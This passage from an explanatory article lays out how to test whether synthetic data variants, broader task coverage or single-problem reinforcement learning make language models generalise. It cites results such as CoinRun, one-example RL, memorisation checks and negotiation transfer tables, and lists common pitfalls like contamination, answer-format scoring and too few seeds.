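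Fifty-one passes over the originals may be too many, and the student trained on them could score lower because it overfits. The developer should save each student at regular intervals and pick its best version using a separate set of problems, not the final tests.

Each student, and an untrained copy, then takes three tests:

1. New examples of the 20 original kinds.
2. Examples of the 20 held-out kinds.
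3. Tasks made by a different process, such as exam questions that people wrote.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Variants beat repeated originals, but only on the original kinds | The variants made the student more reliable at procedures it was already practising |
| Variants also beat repeated originals on held-out kinds | The student learned something more general, or the variants included new kinds |
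| Variants and repeated originals tie, and more kinds does better on held-out kinds | The dataset lacks kinds, and further variants are unlikely to help |
| More kinds wins on held-out kinds but loses on the original ones | The student had too little practice at each original kind |
| Generated data helps on the first two tests but not the third | The student learned habits of the generator, such as its phrasing |
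| All three arms improve equally on every test | Training brought out skills the student already had, or taught it the answer format |

A fourth arm could keep the 1,000 original questions and collect 51 different answers to each. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Does Generating More Help?*, using about 1,800 maths questions and 2,000 physics questions. They trained student models on all the questions, on half of them with twice as many answers each, or on a quarter with four times as many.

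In physics, using all the questions worked best at every budget. In maths, it did as well as using a quarter of them at small budgets and better at large ones. Guo and colleagues also tried personas, different temperatures and selection by embedding. These changed the diversity of the answers, measured by shared words, but didn't consistently improve the students, so a diversity score can't replace the test.

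### Where the method came from

Video game research offers a precedent for plotting results against the number of different training examples. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate any number of levels. The researchers trained agents for the same number of time steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, then tested them on unseen levels.

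| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap | Unseen levels, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.3 |

The agent with the best training score did worst on unseen levels, so the training score alone would have been misleading. The larger network needed far fewer levels to do well, so a developer can't use an experiment on a different model to determine how many examples are needed.

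*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, together called Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and had to pass each one to reach the next. Most learned to pass the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

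All the levels of one game share the same rules and come from the same generator, so the CoinRun and Procgen results correspond to the first test in the plan above, which uses new examples of a trained kind. An agent that scores as well on new CoinRun levels as on its training levels has learned to play CoinRun, but it might fail at any other game.

### Training on a single problem

The repeated-originals arm can use just one problem. In supervised fine-tuning, the student would soon memorise the answer, but in reinforcement learning it writes new attempts each time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of one maths problem, and the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, wrote eight attempts at each copy. The tests included MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

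| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The single problem came from the set of 1,209. Without the one-problem control, the 18-point rise in the average would have looked like evidence that the full set had taught the student many skills, even though one problem was enough to produce it.

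The student probably had most of the necessary skill already. Another problem that worked nearly as well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained student gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 57.8% of attempts. (The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong.) Test scores also kept rising long after the student had learned to solve the one problem it was trained on.

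Much of the gain didn't require information about which answers were right. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the student only to vary its output more, its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. They found that a large part of the improvement, whether the student trained on one problem or the full set, came from correcting the format of its answers, although training on some problems also produced clear gains beyond formatting.

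*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes the prevailing explanation, known as sharpening, that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. The paper followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of such training on arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same, and the only detectable change was at the final answer. This supports the explanation, but only for one small model and one easy task.

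A developer can look for sharpening by giving the student many attempts at each test problem before and after training. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt score but not the 16-attempt score, it has probably made an existing skill more reliable.

Training with random rewards is another check, since they carry no information about correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used them on successive versions of OLMo-2. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some of the latest also reached high accuracy with random ones, which suggests that those versions already had the skill before this training.

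### Was it memory or skill?

Results like these soon came into doubt because of the choice of student model and test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did so for any question on a newer test. The Qwen model had evidently seen many MATH500 questions during pretraining.

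The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. On these, training with correct rewards improved performance steadily, but training with random rewards didn't. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH500 by getting the model to recall memorised answers. They didn't use the new problems to test training on a single problem, so the result casts doubt on MATH500 as a measure of the gain from such training but doesn't prove that the gain came from recall.

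In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the single-problem experiment with two student models and several tests. They trained the models on a maths problem for the maths test and on a logic puzzle for the other tests.

| Student and test | Before | One problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
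| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation puzzles | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |

Training on one problem helped only where the student could already find right answers given several attempts. The Operation puzzles showed no sign of having been in either student's pretraining data, yet both students improved on them, even with random rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore argue that existing ability matters more than leaked questions. Under both explanations, the improvement comes from pretraining rather than from the one problem.

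The SynLogic row is weaker evidence than it looks because the student never solved the chosen puzzle at first, so it had no successes to learn from. When the researchers repeated the test with two puzzles that the student sometimes solved, it got better at puzzles of the same type but not at the others. Training on the full set raised the overall SynLogic score by 41 points, so the student learned things from many puzzles that it could not learn from one.

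### Leaving out one kind at a time

A single group of held-out kinds may happen to be easy or hard, so a leave-one-out experiment holds out each kind in turn. *LatentGym* (2026) does this with four games, including hangman. For each game, it trains a student on the other three, with the same settings and about the same number of steps each time, then compares the student with the untrained model on the held-out game.

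Training on many kinds of tasks doesn't guarantee success on a new kind. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a model trained on eight planning domains scored 9.2% on a ninth, compared with 4.2% for an untrained model. *MindTopo* (2026) left out one of five spatial reasoning tasks at a time and found that transfer was uneven.

A leave-one-out score doesn't show which of the training kinds helped. To find out, a developer can train one student on each kind and test every student on every kind, which produces a transfer table. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) applies this method, using reinforcement learning, to six kinds of negotiation: dividing items (Deal-or-No-Deal), dividing camping supplies (CaSiNo), two kinds of price negotiation (Craigslist and Marketplace), agreeing on job contracts, and scheduling meetings.

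The table shows how many points each student scored above or below the untrained four-billion-parameter model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Items | Camping | Craigslist | Job | Meeting | Marketplace | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | **+7.3** | +1.5 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Camping | +1.4 | **+2.7** | −0.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
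| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | **+26.5** | −3.2 | −3.5 | +31.7 | +5.0 |
| Job | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 | **+11.5** | +7.2 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Meeting | +2.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 | −16.8 | **+23.9** | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | +18.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 | **+66.4** | +0.1 |

Training on either of the two price negotiations improved the score on the other far more than training on anything else did, so they are probably close to being the same kind of task. Transfer also depends on direction. Training on job contracts improved the meeting score by 7.2 points, but training on meetings lowered the job score by 16.8 points.

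Some of the transfer between the price negotiations may come from demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning, because those two students trained on demonstrations first. After the Craigslist demonstrations alone, the model's average score over all six negotiations had already risen from 38.9 to 46.0. Many of the smaller entries could also be due to chance, since the untrained model's job score varied by about three points between evaluations.

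The table had some practical value. When Hua and colleagues trained a single model on all six negotiations in turn, an order based on the table gave an average of 62.7, compared with 56.2 for an order that deliberately went against it.

Transfer doesn't prove that two tasks share a procedure. The only notable transfer in the nine-by-nine table of *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* was from moving cars by ferry to delivering packages, and the paper attributes it to similar transport descriptions. Rewriting one task in different vocabulary would test that explanation.

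### Errors that lead to false conclusions

When test problems come from the same generator as the training data, a student model can score well because it has learned how the generator writes problems. Cobbe and colleagues cite a study in which game-playing agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels. The remedy is to include tasks from another process and report their scores separately.

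If the developer generates variants before splitting the data into training and test sets, rewordings of test problems can leak into the training set. Splitting the original problems first prevents this. Test questions may also have leaked into the student model's pretraining data. To check, the developer can give the student shortened test questions to complete before training it on the new data, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues did. If the student reproduces the missing text, the developer can replace that test with newly written questions.

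**Quality can change along with diversity.** The generator may make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of examples, so the arm with more kinds could score lower because its training answers contain more errors. Havrilla and colleagues found that quality and diversity often trade off. All arms should use the same generator and filters. Before training, the developer should also have someone grade a sample from each arm without knowing which arm it came from, and match the arms for error rate, length and difficulty.

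A new dataset can produce a better model simply because it is larger and the model trains on it for longer. Guo and colleagues had a language model write about four times as many new questions as they had originals. With the same number of answers per question, students trained on the new questions did better. But those students also had about four times as many examples and, since every student made the same number of passes, about four times as many training steps. When the researchers equalised the totals by collecting more answers to the original questions, students trained on the originals did better. If the examples differ in length, the datasets should also match in total tokens.

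**Too few random seeds.** A random seed sets the order of the examples and other chance elements of a run. For CoinRun's larger network with 1,000 levels, scores on unseen levels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across five runs. If each arm has n runs with standard deviation s, then

standard error of the difference between two arms = s × √(2/n)

With s at 2.2, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points for one run per arm, 1.8 for three and 1.4 for five. A difference usually needs to be about twice its standard error to be convincing, so even five runs could miss a real gain of two points. Cobbe and colleagues also generated new training levels for every run. In the plan above, the developer should likewise draw a new selection of kinds for each run, because one lucky selection could otherwise decide the result.

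An average can hide lost skills. Training on Marketplace changed the average score on the other five negotiations by only 0.1 points, although one score rose by 18.4 and another fell by 10.8. Listing the score for each kind of negotiation separately, next to the untrained student's score, reveals such losses.

**Changes in answer format.** A scoring program may miss correct answers that aren't where it looks for them. Models trained with reinforcement learning on maths tend to put their final answer in a marked box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined such models. On one set of science questions, a program that read only the box measured a gain of 30.6 points, while one that also read answers in the surrounding text measured a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs.

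Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, but for almost none in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained differently. Lyu recommends rescoring the stored outputs with a second program, which requires no new training. This check matters for claims like the one in *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) that a single maths problem can improve a model's physics, chemistry and biology.

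The developer should repeat the comparison with a second family of models and a second dataset size, perhaps 5,000 variants as well as 50,000, because the result can depend on both. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the same maths data moved a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Szot and colleagues found that using more apps became preferable as the number of tasks grew.
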